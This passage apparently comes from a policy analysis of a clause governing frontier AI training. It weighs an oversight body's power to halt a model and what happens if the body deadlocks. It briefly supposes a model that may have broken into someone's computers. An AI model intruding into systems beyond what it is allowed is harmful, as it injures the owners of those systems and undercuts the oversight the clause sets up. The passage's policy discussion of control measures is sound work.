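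The clause lets only one developer at a time learn from a larger model, which could give that company a commercial lead. To limit this, the body could make that company share its safety findings with competitors, or have a public laboratory do the training. Because a stop continues until the body rules, a stop caused by a false alarm could last indefinitely if the body deadlocks. Letting the stop lapse after 30 days would prevent that, but it would restart a model that may have just broken into someone's computers.
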